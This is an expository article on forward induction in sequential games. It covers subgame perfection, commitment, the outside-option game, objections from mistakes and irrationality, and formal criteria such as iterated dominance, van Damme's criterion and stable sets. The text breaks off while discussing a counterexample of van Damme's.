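# Forward induction in sequential games with commitment: what it rules out and where it fails

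## Subgame perfect equilibrium, commitment and games with several equilibria

Forward induction is a principle in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results also depend on what other people decide. It applies to games played in stages and treats a player's earlier move as evidence of what that player intends to do next. The standard solution for such games, subgame perfect equilibrium, often allows several predictions for the same game, some of them rather odd. Forward induction is one of the better-known grounds for discarding the odd ones.

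### Strategies and Nash equilibrium

Game theorists draw a game played in stages as a tree. Each fork belongs to one player, and its branches are the moves that player can make. Each tip of the tree lists a payoff for every player, a number that measures how much the player likes that outcome. The payoff covers everything the player cares about, including fairness as well as money. When two players move at once, the tree shows one moving first and the other moving without seeing that move, which is equivalent.

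Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 2* of a graduate course at MIT, defines a strategy in a sequential game as a complete contingent plan, which names an action for every point at which the player might have to act, including points that play never reaches. Most of the trouble in this subject comes from those unreached points.

In a standard example, a firm decides whether to enter a market where another firm, the incumbent, has a monopoly. The payoffs here are from Mailath (2018), *Modeling Strategic Behavior*. If the entrant stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent gets 4. If it enters, the incumbent can fight, which gives the entrant −1 and the incumbent 1, or accommodate, which gives the entrant 1 and the incumbent 2.

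A Nash equilibrium is a list of strategies, one per player, such that no player can do better by switching to another strategy while the others keep to theirs. In symbols, the list $s^*$ is a Nash equilibrium if

$$u_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(s_i, s_{-i}^*)$$

for every player $i$ and every strategy $s_i$ that this player could use instead, where $u_i$ is player $i$'s payoff and $s_{-i}^*$ stands for what everybody else does. The usual argument for it, which van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, sets out at length, is that a theory of rational play should survive the players' knowing it. If the theory recommends one strategy to each player and somebody would gain by ignoring the recommendation, the theory defeats itself.

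The entry game has two pure-strategy Nash equilibria. In one, the entrant enters and the incumbent accommodates. The entrant gets 1 rather than the 0 it would get by staying out, and the incumbent gets 2 rather than the 1 it would get by fighting. In the other, the entrant stays out and the incumbent plans to fight any entry. Neither gains by switching, because the entrant would get −1 instead of 0 by entering, and the incumbent gets 4 whatever it plans when the entrant stays out.

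### Subgame perfection and what happens off the path

The second equilibrium rests on an empty threat. Once the entrant is in, the incumbent gets 1 from fighting and 2 from accommodating, so it will accommodate. The entrant can work this out beforehand and should enter. The German game theorist Reinhard Selten raised this objection in general form in 1965 and proposed applying Nash's test to the parts of a game as well as to the whole.

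These parts are called subgames. A subgame starts at a fork where everyone knows what has happened so far, and it contains everything that can follow. If one player moves without having seen another's move, no subgame can start between the two moves, because that would give the second player information he does not have. A subgame perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that is a Nash equilibrium in the whole game and in every subgame. In the entry game, the incumbent's decision after entry is a subgame with one player, and its only equilibrium is to accommodate. "Stay out, and fight if there is entry" is therefore not subgame perfect, and the only subgame perfect equilibrium is "go in, and accommodate".

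One can solve a game this simple by backward induction, which means working back from the end on the assumption that later play will be rational whatever came before. One finds the best move at the last decision point, assumes it will be played, treats what remains as a shorter game, and repeats. If several players act at once in the last stage, one uses a Nash equilibrium of that stage instead of a best move. Van Damme notes that every finite game has at least one subgame perfect equilibrium if players may randomise.

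A fork or a subgame is on the path of an equilibrium if play reaches it when everyone follows that equilibrium, and off the path if not. Changing only its own off-path plan doesn't affect a player's payoff. As Mailath points out, the incumbent in the bad equilibrium is therefore indifferent between fighting and accommodating, because the entrant stays out. Nash's definition allows either choice, but subgame perfection requires the incumbent to choose as if the entrant had gone in.

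Off-path play also matters when the threat behind it is credible. If the incumbent in the entry game got 3 from a fight instead of 1, it would fight any entry, and the entrant would stay out for that reason alone, so no fight would ever take place. An equilibrium specifies both what players do and what would happen if they deviated, and players follow it because they expect to gain nothing by deviating. Game theorists call the equilibrium that players expect within a given subgame the continuation equilibrium. An off-path continuation equilibrium can support an outcome even though no one ever observes it.

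### Commitment

In the original entry game, the incumbent gets 2 but would have got 4 if the entrant had believed the threat. The incumbent is worse off because it is free to accommodate. The American economist Thomas Schelling made this situation famous. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes a class of tactics whose essence is "some voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice".

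His example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000. The seller knows the true figure, so the buyer gains nothing by claiming that $16,000 is the limit. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he loses $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. Refusing to pay more would have been a bluff before the bet, but now it is rational, so the seller can either accept $16,000 or keep the house.

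The bet influences the seller only if the seller knows about it and it is irrevocable. Schelling saw that the buyer might be able to get out of this one, because the seller could offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980, first published in 1960) broadened the notion of commitment to cover any manoeuvre that removes the option of backing down, hands the decision to someone with a motive to go through with it, or attaches a large enough penalty to backing down. In the entry game, the incumbent's penalty for accommodating would have to be more than 1 to bring its payoff from accommodating below the 1 it gets from fighting. With a smaller penalty, the incumbent would still accommodate entry and would also incur the penalty.

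Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, credits Schelling's questions about threats and promises with leading Selten and others to return to games with an explicit order of moves. Most theorists of the 1950s had reduced such games to a single simultaneous choice.

Schelling remarked that a commitment gives the player who makes it the "first move". Two old economic models, in which two firms choose how much of a good to produce, mark the extremes of commitment. In the Stackelberg model, the leader publicly fixes a single quantity, and the follower sees it and responds. In the Cournot model, the leader fixes nothing beforehand, and both firms choose at the same time. The leader's equilibrium payoffs in these models are called the Stackelberg payoff and the Cournot payoff.

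Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2022), in *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, use a duopoly to show how much the outcomes with and without commitment can differ. With their parameters, a leader who produces $x$ against a follower who produces $y$ earns $x - xy - 0.6x^2$, and the follower's profit has the same form with the letters swapped. The follower's best reply to $x$ is $(1-x)/1.2$, or zero once $x$ reaches 1. In the only Nash equilibrium without commitment, each firm produces 5/11 and earns about 0.12. A leader who can commit produces 1. The follower then produces nothing, and the leader earns 0.4, more than three times as much as without commitment.

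That last step depends on the leader's commitment. With the follower out of the market, the leader would earn slightly more by producing 5/6 than 1. If the leader were still free to cut back, the follower would foresee the cut and produce something, and the firms would end up at 5/11 each. Bizzotto and colleagues study cases between full commitment and none, in which leaders can rule out some of their actions but cannot commit to a single one.

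The Stackelberg model also shows subgame perfection at its best. In one of Mailath's exercises, with different demand figures, the follower threatens to flood the market unless the leader produces the quantity the follower names. This threat can support any quantity in a Nash equilibrium, from zero up to the point where the price no longer covers the leader's cost, so Nash equilibrium gives almost no prediction. But flooding the market would be ruinous for the follower too. The follower has only one best reply to each quantity, and a leader who expects that reply has only one optimal quantity.

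### When a subgame has more than one equilibrium

That success depends on each subgame after the first move leaving one player with one best choice, as in the entry game and the Stackelberg model. If two players act at once in a subgame, it may have several equilibria.

Wolitzky has an example small enough to check by hand. Player 1 can stay out, which ends the game with 2 for player 1 and 5 for player 2. That sure 2 is player 1's outside option. Or player 1 can go in, and then both choose simultaneously, player 1 between Up and Down and player 2 between Left and Right, with these payoffs (player 1's first):

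| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 1, 4 |

Up with Left and Down with Right are both equilibria of the subgame. In a third equilibrium, both players randomise and each has an expected payoff of 0.8. If the players expect Up and Left, player 1 goes in, because that yields 4 rather than the 2 from staying out. If they expect Down and Right, player 1 stays out, because going in would yield only 1. Both cases are subgame perfect equilibria of the whole game, but player 2 gets 1 in the first and 5 in the second.

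Unlike the bad equilibrium of the entry game, this one does not rely on a bluff. If play reached the subgame and player 2 expected Down, Right would be the best reply, with a payoff of 4 rather than 0. If player 1 expected Right, Down would be the best reply. The play that player 1 expects after entering, and that keeps player 1 out, is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the subgame, which is all that subgame perfection requires of it.

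Such cases cannot always be settled by assuming that players reach an equilibrium that is better for everyone. In Wolitzky's subgame, player 1 prefers one of the two equilibria in which neither player randomises, and player 2 prefers the other. Even where interests agree, Myerson argues against building the assumption into the theory. In his example, two people choose whether to be friendly or aggressive. Both get 50 if both are friendly and 20 if both are aggressive. If only one is friendly, that player gets 0 and the aggressive one gets 40. Mutual aggression is worse for both than mutual friendliness, but it is an equilibrium because a player who alone switched to being friendly would get 0 instead of 20. Myerson says that a theorist who ruled out this equilibrium in advance would fail to see societies that are stuck in it.

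The bad equilibrium can even be useful. Myerson puts a different game before this one, a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual friendliness gives each player 30, mutual aggression gives each 20, and a lone aggressor gets 50. Played once on its own, its only equilibrium is mutual aggression. When the second game follows, there is also a subgame perfect equilibrium in which both players are friendly in the first round, then play the good equilibrium if both were friendly and the bad one otherwise. A player who is aggressive in the first round gains 20 but then loses 30 in the second, so neither tries it, and each gets 80 over the two rounds. Another subgame perfect equilibrium, with aggression throughout, gives each player 40. Choosing which continuation equilibria to eliminate therefore requires care, because the threat of a bad one sustains friendliness in the first round.

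Subgame perfection lets play in a subgame depend on what happened earlier, but it doesn't restrict how, since any equilibrium of the subgame may follow any history. Selten's reasoning, in van Damme's account, was that once play has reached a subgame, everything outside it is strategically irrelevant. This seems right for judging whether a threat is empty, but less obviously right when the players must guess which of several equilibria they are in. Player 2, about to choose between Left and Right, knows that player 1 has just turned down a sure 2, which the payoff table doesn't show. That may be a reason to rule out some of the subgame's equilibria.

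## The forward induction argument, premise by premise

Wolitzky's example comes from Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens, who argued in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria* (1986) that turning down a sure payoff can determine how the rest of the game is played. Myerson's textbook *Game Theory* (1991) has a version with different payoffs, which makes it easy to see what happens as the outside option grows or shrinks.

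### The game and its equilibria

Player 1 can stay out, which gives her 4 and player 2 nothing. Or she can go in, and then both choose at once, she between $x_1$ and $y_1$ and he between $x_2$ and $y_2$:

| | $x_2$ | $y_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |
| $y_1$ | 0, 0 | 3, 4 |

The subgame has three equilibria. Two are in pure strategies: $x_1, x_2$, which pays (5, 1), and $y_1, y_2$, which pays (3, 4). In the third, both players randomise, so each must be indifferent between their two actions. If player 1 chooses $x_1$ with probability $p$, player 2 expects $p$ from $x_2$ and $4(1-p)$ from $y_2$, and these are equal when $p = 4/5$. If player 2 chooses $x_2$ with probability $q$, player 1 expects $5q$ from $x_1$ and $3(1-q)$ from $y_1$, and these are equal when $q = 3/8$. Player 1's expected payoff is then 15/8, a little under 2, and player 2's is 4/5.

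Only the first of these payoffs is higher than the 4 player 1 is sure to get by staying out. The whole game therefore has three subgame perfect equilibria. In one, she goes in and the players choose $x_1, x_2$. In the other two, she stays out because she expects that after entry the players would either choose $y_1, y_2$ or both randomise.

### The argument

Suppose everyone expects player 1 to stay out because $y_1, y_2$ would follow entry, but she enters anyway. In this equilibrium, player 2 plays $y_2$ after entry. But if player 1 plans to play $y_1$, she has given up a sure 4 for at most 3, whereas $x_1$ could give her 5. So if she chose rationally, she is playing $x_1$, and player 2's best reply is $x_2$. She can work this out before she moves, so she enters. This reasoning eliminates both equilibria in which she stays out.

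Kohlberg and Mertens compare entry to a speech by player 1. She reminds player 2 that she gave up a sure payoff to play, that her move is already made, and that they can no longer talk, then leaves him to think it over. Player 2 can work out the content of this speech without hearing it, from the payoffs and her decision to enter.

Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, repeat the argument with the original payoffs and conclude that staying out "cannot possibly represent a self-enforcing assessment of the game", meaning that players who all expected it would have reason to abandon it. They add that the order of moves inside the subgame makes no difference. If player 2 chose first, he would reason about what player 1 is going to do instead of what she has done, and reach the same answer.

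The argument is persuasive even when the inference hurts player 2. With Myerson's payoffs both players gain from it, since (5, 1) is better for each of them than (4, 0). But with the original payoffs, player 2 gets 5 if player 1 stays out and only 1 if she goes in and he draws the inference, so he would be better off if she believed he would not draw it.

The argument depends on all of the following:

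1. Player 1 went in on purpose.
2. She is rational, in the sense that she does what pays her best given what she expects.
3. She expected to get more than the 4 she gave up.
4. Only one equilibrium of the subgame gives her more than 4.
5. Player 2 knows all this.
6. Player 1 knows that he knows it.

Some of these are much safer than others.

### Entry by mistake

The obvious rival explanation is that player 1 meant to stay out and entered by mistake, giving up the 4. If so, her entry is no evidence about what she will do next, and $y_1, y_2$ is as good an equilibrium of the subgame as it was before.

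Theorists have built on this idea. Hillas and Kohlberg report that Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 theory attaches a small probability of error to every move, and that Robert Aumann held that players can be fully rational only if each allows a small probability that the others are not. When neither equilibrium of a subgame is better for both players, as here, Harsanyi and Selten multiply together what each player would lose by switching alone, and pick the equilibrium with the larger product. The product is 5 × 1 = 5 for $x_1, x_2$ and 3 × 4 = 12 for $y_1, y_2$, so player 1 should expect $y_1, y_2$ and stay out. Balkenborg and Nagel (2016) ran an experiment on a game where this theory and forward induction conflict in the same way, and the theory fitted their data much better.

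Hillas and Kohlberg reply that one can sensibly analyse a game without mistakes. They say their approach is more general, because anyone who believes in mistakes can write the probabilities of mistakes into the game and analyse the resulting game.

It is worth doing so. Suppose player 1 intends to stay out but goes in by accident with probability $\varepsilon$, and then plays $y_1$. Suppose also that with probability $\delta$ she goes in on purpose and plays $x_1$. When player 2 finds himself in the subgame, the probability that she is playing $x_1$ is

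$$\frac{\delta}{\delta + \varepsilon}.$$

He prefers $x_2$ only if this probability is more than 4/5, which means deliberate entry must be more than four times as likely as accidental entry. But in an equilibrium where player 1 expects $y_2$ and stays out, $\delta$ is zero, so any entry is an accident, however small $\varepsilon$ is. Player 2's best response is then $y_2$, and player 1 does best to stay out. Allowing for mistakes therefore restores the equilibrium that forward induction removed. Hillas and Kohlberg could fairly say that this is a different game, but it is hard to think of a real game in which nobody ever makes a mistake.

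Assuming that people take more care to avoid larger losses doesn't help either. In proper equilibrium, a refinement Myerson proposed in 1978, players make mistakes with larger losses far less often than those with smaller ones. If player 1 expects $y_2$, she loses 1 by going in and playing $y_1$, since she gets 3 instead of 4, but loses all 4 by going in and playing $x_1$. The mistake ending in $y_1$ is therefore more likely, so player 2 should again answer with $y_2$.

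Forward induction must therefore also assume that player 2 prefers a deliberate explanation of a surprising move to an accidental one whenever a deliberate one is available. Man (2009) formalizes this assumption in *Forward Induction Equilibrium* by having players treat plans that could have made sense for a rational opponent as infinitely more likely than plans that could not. In this example, any ratio above four to one would be enough. Wolitzky attaches a similar condition in his lecture, saying that the reasoning makes sense if unexpected moves are "deliberate attempts to influence opponents' play".

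Whether a move is deliberate depends on the case. A firm that has spent a year building a factory in a new market did not do so by accident. Someone who clicked the wrong one of two buttons may well have done so by accident, and an opponent who knows how easy that is has little reason to infer anything from the click.

### Irrational players and unknown payoffs

Player 1 might also have gone in deliberately but foolishly. Battigalli, Catonini and De Vito (2025), in *Sequential Games*, show how much depends on this possibility. In their version of the game, each player gets 2 if Player 1 stays out, and the subgame's two pure-strategy equilibria have payoffs (3, 1) and (1, 3).

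They first assume only that, at the start of the game, the players believe in each other's rationality, believe that the others believe in it, and so on. This doesn't exclude staying out. Player 2 can start out certain that player 1 will rationally stay out. If she goes in, his belief proves false, and he can conclude that she isn't following a rational plan. He may then expect her to play the action that gives her a payoff of at most 1, and his best reply to that action makes it sensible for her to stay out.

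They then make a stronger assumption, that player 2 keeps believing player 1 is rational as long as some rational plan fits what she has done. Here, going in and trying for 3 is such a plan. Under this assumption, going in is the only choice left to her. Player 2 must therefore believe she is rational both before play begins and just after she has done something he was sure she wouldn't do.

A move that looks foolish may also come from a player whose preferences differ from the stated payoffs. In Myerson's game, a player 1 who secretly valued $y_1, y_2$ at 4.5 would have a good reason to go in and play $y_1$. Hillas and Kohlberg describe general results on this point by Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine (1988) and by Reny. If players may take an unexpected move as a sign that the mover is irrational, or has payoffs other than the stated ones, any equilibrium that is robust to some pattern of small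 trembles in the choice of whole strategies is self-enforcing. The equilibrium in which player 1 stays out and player 2 would play $y_2$ meets that condition, because $y_2$ is player 2's best reply if player 1 trembles towards $y_1$ more often than towards $x_1$.

### What player 1 must have expected

If player 1 enters and plays $x_1$, her expected payoff is $5q$, where $q$ is the probability she assigns to $x_2$. Staying out gives her a sure 4, so if she is rational, she enters only when $q > 4/5$. Her entry is therefore evidence about what she expects as well as what she plans to do.

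This is hard to reconcile with the equilibrium under test. If she had accepted that equilibrium in full, she would have expected $y_2$ and stayed out. So if she is rational and goes in, she didn't accept it in full. The argument must therefore allow a rational player to doubt what an equilibrium specifies for a subgame that nobody was supposed to reach.

Man handles this by assuming that a player who deviates knows the outcome the others expect but may be unsure what would follow a deviation. She explains that some such assumption is necessary because, if player 1 were certain of $y_2$, staying out would be her only best reply. Going in would then be irrational whatever she did next, and player 2 would have no grounds for thinking $x_1$ more likely than $y_1$. The doubt is easy to defend, because people who always see player 1 stay out never see what would happen if she went in. But someone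 who thinks of an equilibrium as an expectation that the players fully share, both on and off the path, need not accept this doubt and can treat entry as an error to which $y_2$ remains the right response.

Both readings of player 1's entry are consistent. If she went in because she expected $x_2$, then player 2 should play $x_2$, and her expectation was correct. If she went in by accident or out of confusion and will now play $y_1$, he should play $y_2$, and she should have stayed out. Forward induction selects the first reading because it treats her as rational, so the principle is justified only to the extent that player 2 has good reason to keep believing she is rational.

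The payoffs affect how believable the first reading is. With Myerson's numbers, player 1 risks 4 to gain 1, so she must be more than 80 per cent sure of player 2 to go in. With Kohlberg and Mertens's numbers, she risks 2 to gain 2, so she need only be more than 50 per cent sure. The argument is the same in both games, but it is much easier to imagine a sensible person going in with the second set of payoffs.

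### Who has to know what

Battigalli and colleagues reach their result in three steps, given here in Myerson's notation. First, a rational player 1 will not play $y_1$ after going in. Second, when player 2 sees her go in, he still believes she is rational, so he plays $x_2$. Third, player 1 foresees this and goes in.

If the last step fails, player 2 would still act on the inference, but he never gets to move. If player 1 doubts that he will understand her entry, she stays out and takes the 4. Someone watching them play could not tell whether player 2 would have drawn the inference.

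Player 2 can reason this way before seeing player 1 go in because, as Man points out, his choice matters only if she does. He can list her three plans as the rows of a table (stay out, go in for $x_1$, go in for $y_1$) and ask which of the last two a rational player might use. Going in for $y_1$ gives her a lower payoff than staying out whatever he does, so he should prepare for $x_1$.

He does need to know what she gave up, and the argument can fail if he is even slightly unsure. Suppose there is one chance in a hundred that player 1's outside option is worth only 1 instead of 4, and that only she knows which. She plans to stay out if it is worth 4 and to go in and play $y_1$ if it is worth 1, while player 2 plans to play $y_2$. Neither gains by departing from this plan. Going in gets her 3 when the option is worth 1, and would get her at most 3 when it is worth 4. When player 2 sees her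 go in, he correctly infers that she had little to lose and is playing $y_1$, so $y_2$ is his best reply. The same plan would work if the chance were one in a million.

### Changing the outside option

Suppose player 1's sure payoff is $w$ instead of 4, with the subgame unchanged. How much the argument removes depends on how $w$ compares with the three payoffs she can expect in the subgame, which are 5, 3 and 15/8.

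| Sure payoff $w$ | What player 1 does in the three subgame perfect equilibria | What forward induction removes |
|---|---|---|
| Above 5 | Stays out in all three | Nothing |
| Between 3 and 5 | Goes in if she expects $x_1, x_2$, otherwise stays out | Both equilibria in which she stays out |
| Between 15/8 and 3 | Goes in if she expects $x_1, x_2$ or $y_1, y_2$, stays out if she expects both to randomise | The equilibrium in which she stays out |
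| Below 15/8 | Goes in in all three | Nothing |

The argument is strongest when $w$ is between 3 and 5. Playing $y_1$ can then never bring her as much as $w$, so player 2 only has to assume that she wouldn't choose a plan that is bound to pay less than staying out. He doesn't have to assume that she expects an equilibrium of the subgame. He can draw the same inference about her action throughout this range, but what he can infer about her beliefs depends on $w$. She needs $q$ to be more than $w/5$, which is 62 per cent when $w$ is 3.1 and 98 per cent when $w$ is 4.9. At 4.9 she would be risking 4.9 to gain 0.1. Few rational people would do that, so as $w$ approaches 5, player 2 has more reason to suspect that she entered by mistake, even though deliberate entry would show more confidence in him.

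When $w$ is between 15/8 and 3, it makes sense for a player who expects $y_2$ to go in and play $y_1$, so entry no longer reveals whether she will play $x_1$ or $y_1$. It shows only that she expected more than $w$, which she would not get in the equilibrium where both players randomise. If the players are certain to reach one of the other two equilibria, she does better by going in, and this rules out the equilibrium in which she stays out.

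This exclusion is weaker than the one above, because it relies on the players reaching some equilibrium once she is in. Player 2 learns only that she is playing either $x_1$ or $y_1$ for a good reason, which he might have guessed anyway. If he puts the probability of $x_1$ at exactly 4/5, he is indifferent and may randomise as in the third equilibrium. If player 1 suspects this, she can rationally stay out. Assuming that the players are rational, without also assuming that they coordinate on an equilibrium, is therefore not enough to exclude staying out in this range.

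If player 1's outside option is worth less than 15/8, player 2 learns nothing from player 1's entry. Whatever probability player 1 assigns to $x_2$, the better of her two actions in the subgame has an expected payoff of at least 15/8, so she enters if she is rational. Player 2 can learn from player 1's choice only if some other expectation would have led player 1 to choose differently.

When $w$ is above 5, no expectation could justify going in. Player 2 can explain it only by a slip, irrationality or payoffs he doesn't know about, and he can't infer from any of these which action comes next. This failure doesn't change the prediction here, because player 1 stays out in all three equilibria.

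### One person, two moves

Myerson points out that the inference works only if the same person makes both moves. Suppose a company's board decides whether to go in, and a local manager with the same payoffs as the board then chooses between $x_1$ and $y_1$. Subgame perfection gives the same three equilibria as before, but forward induction no longer removes any of them.

With a single player 1, the plan to go in and play $y_1$ was irrational because it meant choosing at most 3 over a sure 4. Now the board decides whether to go in and the manager decides what to play, so neither makes that choice. The board is rational to go in if it expects the manager to play $x_1$ and player 2 to play $x_2$. The manager never had the option of taking the 4, and is rational to play $y_1$ if player 2 seems likely to play $y_2$. So player 2 can be sure that both are rational and still expect $y_1$.

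Hillas and Kohlberg argue that replacing a player with separate agents does not change which behaviour is self-enforcing if only one of the agents can move in any single play of the game. Their argument fails when two of the agents might move in the same play, because what one agent does may be evidence about the other. It therefore fails here, since the board and the manager both move whenever the company goes in.

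Man draws the related conclusion that "a subgame cannot be treated as a game on its own". Nothing is wrong with $y_1, y_2$ when the subgame is considered alone. The only argument against it comes from the previous move, and that argument applies in the subgame only because the player who made the move is still playing. If the board chooses to enter and the manager then plays the subgame, player 2 knows what the board expected but still has to judge whether the manager expects the same.

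## Formal versions of forward induction

According to Guarino (2023), in *Revealing Sequential Rationality and Forward Induction*, Elon Kohlberg first presented forward induction in an unpublished contribution to a conference in 1981. Guarino divides the later literature into work that starts from an equilibrium and uses forward induction to test it, and work that starts from how the players reason, without assuming an equilibrium.

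Forward induction has no single agreed definition, but five matter most. Van Damme's criterion, Kohlberg and Mertens's stable sets, and Govindan and Wilson's relevant strategies select among equilibria. Repeated deletion of dominated strategies and strong rationalizability do not assume equilibrium.

In the outside-option game with Kohlberg and Mertens's payoffs, all five versions can exclude staying out, though some need extra assumptions. The table below shows that game's strategic form, which lists player 1's complete plans instead of her separate moves.

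| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 2, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Go in, Up | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Go in, Down | 0, 0 | 1, 4 |

In the equilibria being tested, player 1 stays out and player 2 plans to play Left with some probability $q$. Going in and playing Up would give player 1 an expected payoff of $4q$, so she is willing to stay out as long as $q$ is at most 1/2.

### Deleting dominated strategies

A strategy $s_i$ is weakly dominated if player $i$ has another strategy $t_i$, possibly a random mixture, such that

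$$u_i(t_i, s_{-i}) \ge u_i(s_i, s_{-i})$$

whatever the others do, with a strict inequality in at least one case. If the inequality is strict in every case, $s_i$ is strictly dominated. To apply the procedure, one deletes dominated strategies from the table, checks whether others have become dominated in the smaller table, and repeats until none are left.

In the outside-option game, staying out strictly dominates going in and playing Down, because 2 is more than either 0 or 1. Once that strategy is eliminated, Left weakly dominates Right, because player 2 gets 5 from either if player 1 stays out, but gets 1 from Left and 0 from Right if player 1 goes in and plays Up. With Right eliminated, player 1 gets 4 by going in and playing Up and 2 by staying out, so she goes in.

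The result can depend on the order of deletion. Hillas and Kohlberg reproduce a small game of Kohlberg and Mertens's that shows this:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 3, 2 | 2, 2 |
| B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| M | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

T strictly dominates both M and B. If one deletes B first, L weakly dominates R, and the players end up at T and L with payoffs (3, 2). If one deletes M first, R weakly dominates L, and they end up at T and R with payoffs (2, 2). If one deletes M and B together, player 2 is indifferent between L and R, and no more strategies can be deleted.

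A theorist can fix the order of deletion by a rule, such as deleting every weakly dominated strategy in each round. Hillas and Kohlberg object that any such rule implicitly assumes that players regard a strategy deleted late as infinitely more likely than one deleted early. In their example, the rule deletes two of player 1's strategies together and ends with a single prediction for both players. Only one of the two is a best reply to what the rule predicts for player 2, so there is good reason to think the other less likely. If one deletes only the less likely strategy first, the best reply survives to the end, and so does an additional strategy of player 2's.

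Hillas and Kohlberg accept one version as well founded, in which one round of deleting weakly dominated strategies is followed by any number of rounds of deleting only strictly dominated ones. Dekel and Fudenberg derived it in 1990 from slight uncertainty about payoffs. But in the outside-option game, it does not exclude staying out. The first round deletes only going in and playing Down. Right is then weakly but not strictly dominated, so it survives, and player 1 may still stay out for fear that player 2 will play it. Forward induction therefore needs the stronger assumption that player 2 treats Down as vanishingly unlikely compared with Up.

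### Van Damme's criterion

In 1989 Eric van Damme proposed a test that compares the outside option with the equilibria of the subgame. Hauk and Hurkens (1999), in *On Forward Induction and Evolutionary and Strategic Stability*, give it a formal statement. Player 1 chooses between a sure payoff $x$ and a two-player subgame whose payoffs are generic, meaning that they contain no coincidental ties. Suppose the subgame has an equilibrium $s^*$ such that

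$$u_1(s^*) > x > u_1(s)$$

for every other equilibrium $s$ of the subgame. Then the only plausible outcome is that player 1 goes in and the players follow $s^*$. Van Damme adds that $s^*$ must be "viable", which means that it must meet whatever other standard of rationality the theorist uses, such as avoiding weakly dominated strategies.

In the outside-option game, the subgame's equilibria give player 1 payoffs of 4, 1 and 0.8, and only 4 is more than the 2 she is sure to get from the outside option. She should therefore enter the subgame, and the players should choose Up and Left. The criterion does not apply when two equilibria of the subgame give her more than the outside option, or when none does.

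Van Damme defends the criterion in two ways in a later survey, *Refinements of Nash equilibrium* (1991). The first is that player 1, by going in, signals unambiguously that she will follow $s^*$. The second is that player 2 may be unsure at first whether the convention is to stay out or to go in and follow $s^*$, but once he has to move, he knows that it isn't to stay out.

Both defences assume that a player who enters the subgame expects an equilibrium to be played there. The deletion argument did not need this assumption, because Down was a bad plan whatever player 2 did. Van Damme's criterion can therefore settle games in which no strategy is dominated, but only if one accepts the assumption.

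Hauk and Hurkens found games where even that assumption is not enough. In one, player 1's outside option is worth 37.5. Her preferred equilibrium pays her about 37.7 and has each player choose each of three actions with probability 1/3. The other equilibria pay her less than 37.5. If her entry convinces player 2 that she will randomise in this way, his three actions all pay him the same, so he has no reason to randomise as the equilibrium requires. On average, one of his actions would give her about 65.3, but the others would give her only 25 and about 22.7. She therefore has good reason to stay out even if he has understood her perfectly. Hauk and Hurkens would limit the criterion to games in which every best reply by player 2 to $s^*$ gives player 1 more than her outside option.

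### Stable sets

Kohlberg and Mertens require a stable set of equilibria to survive every pattern of small mistakes, whereas refinements such as Myerson's proper equilibrium accept an equilibrium if it survives one suitable pattern.

Govindan and Wilson (2006), in *Sufficient conditions for stable equilibria*, state the condition as follows. For each player $i$, take a small probability $\delta_i$ and a mixture $\eta_i$ that gives some weight to every strategy the player has. Whenever player $i$ chooses $s_i$, replace that choice with

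$$(1-\delta_i)\,s_i + \delta_i\,\eta_i.$$

A closed set $S$ of Nash equilibria passes the test if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a bound such that the altered game has an equilibrium within $\varepsilon$ of $S$ for all mixtures $\eta_i$ and all $\delta_i$ below the bound. Kohlberg and Mertens call $S$ stable if it passes and no smaller closed subset does.

Stability applies to sets of equilibria because in some games no single equilibrium survives every pattern of mistakes. In the game with T, M and B, player 1 always intends to play T. If her mistakes lead to M more often than to B, player 2 must play L, and if they lead to B more often, he must play R. Neither (T, L) nor (T, R) survives every pattern alone, but together they form a stable set. Every finite game has at least one stable set. When the payoffs in the game tree are generic, at least one stable set contains only equilibria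 that lead to the same outcome.

Suppose that player 1 usually stays out in the outside-option game, and that her mistakes lead to Up nine times as often as to Down. When she goes in, player 2 gives Up a probability of 9/10. He prefers Left whenever that probability is above 4/5, so he plays Left, and player 1 does better by going in on purpose. She has no reason to lower the probability by sometimes choosing Down deliberately, because her payoff from Down is never more than 1. The game with these mistakes therefore has no equilibrium in which she usually stays out, so staying out is not stable. Going in and playing Up, with player 2 replying Left, is a stable set on its own, because each player would lose by switching, even with small mistakes.

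This condition is demanding. If mistakes led mainly to Down, player 1 would stay out, and someone who knows that people make mistakes of that kind has no obvious reason to consider other kinds. Stability suits a theorist who wants a prediction that doesn't depend on a theory of mistakes.

Kohlberg and Mertens proved that a stable set of a game contains a stable set of any smaller game formed by deleting a weakly dominated strategy. The same holds when the deleted strategy is never a weak best response, meaning that it is not optimal against any equilibrium in the set. They called this second property forward induction. In the outside-option game, it removes Down, whose payoff is less than 2 against every equilibrium in which player 1 stays out.

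A strategy can fail this test without being dominated. In an example from van Damme's survey, two people play the same game twice. Each chooses "strong" or "weak". If their choices differ, the strong player gets 3 and the weak one gets 1. If they match, both get 0. Suppose they expect player 1 to be strong and player 2 to be weak in both rounds, which gives player 2 a total of 2. If player 2 is strong in the first round instead, he gets 0. If he is then weak in the second, his total is at most 1, so this plan is never a best response to the expected play. If he is strong again, he could get 3. Player 1 should therefore expect him to be strong again and should give way, which makes player 2's deviation profitable. The outcome in which player 2 gives way twice is therefore not stable, but the outcome in which the players take turns is.

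Stability and van Damme's criterion disagree in a game that van Damme designed for the purpose. Player 1 can stay out, which gives both players 2, or go in and play the following subgame:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 3, 3 | 0, 2 | 3, 0 |
| D | 0, 0 | 3, 2 | 0, 3 |

The subgame has one equilibrium in pure strategies, (U, L), which gives player 1 a payoff of 3. In the other two equilibria, the players randomise and she gets 1.5. Under van Damme's criterion, she therefore enters the subgame and plays U.

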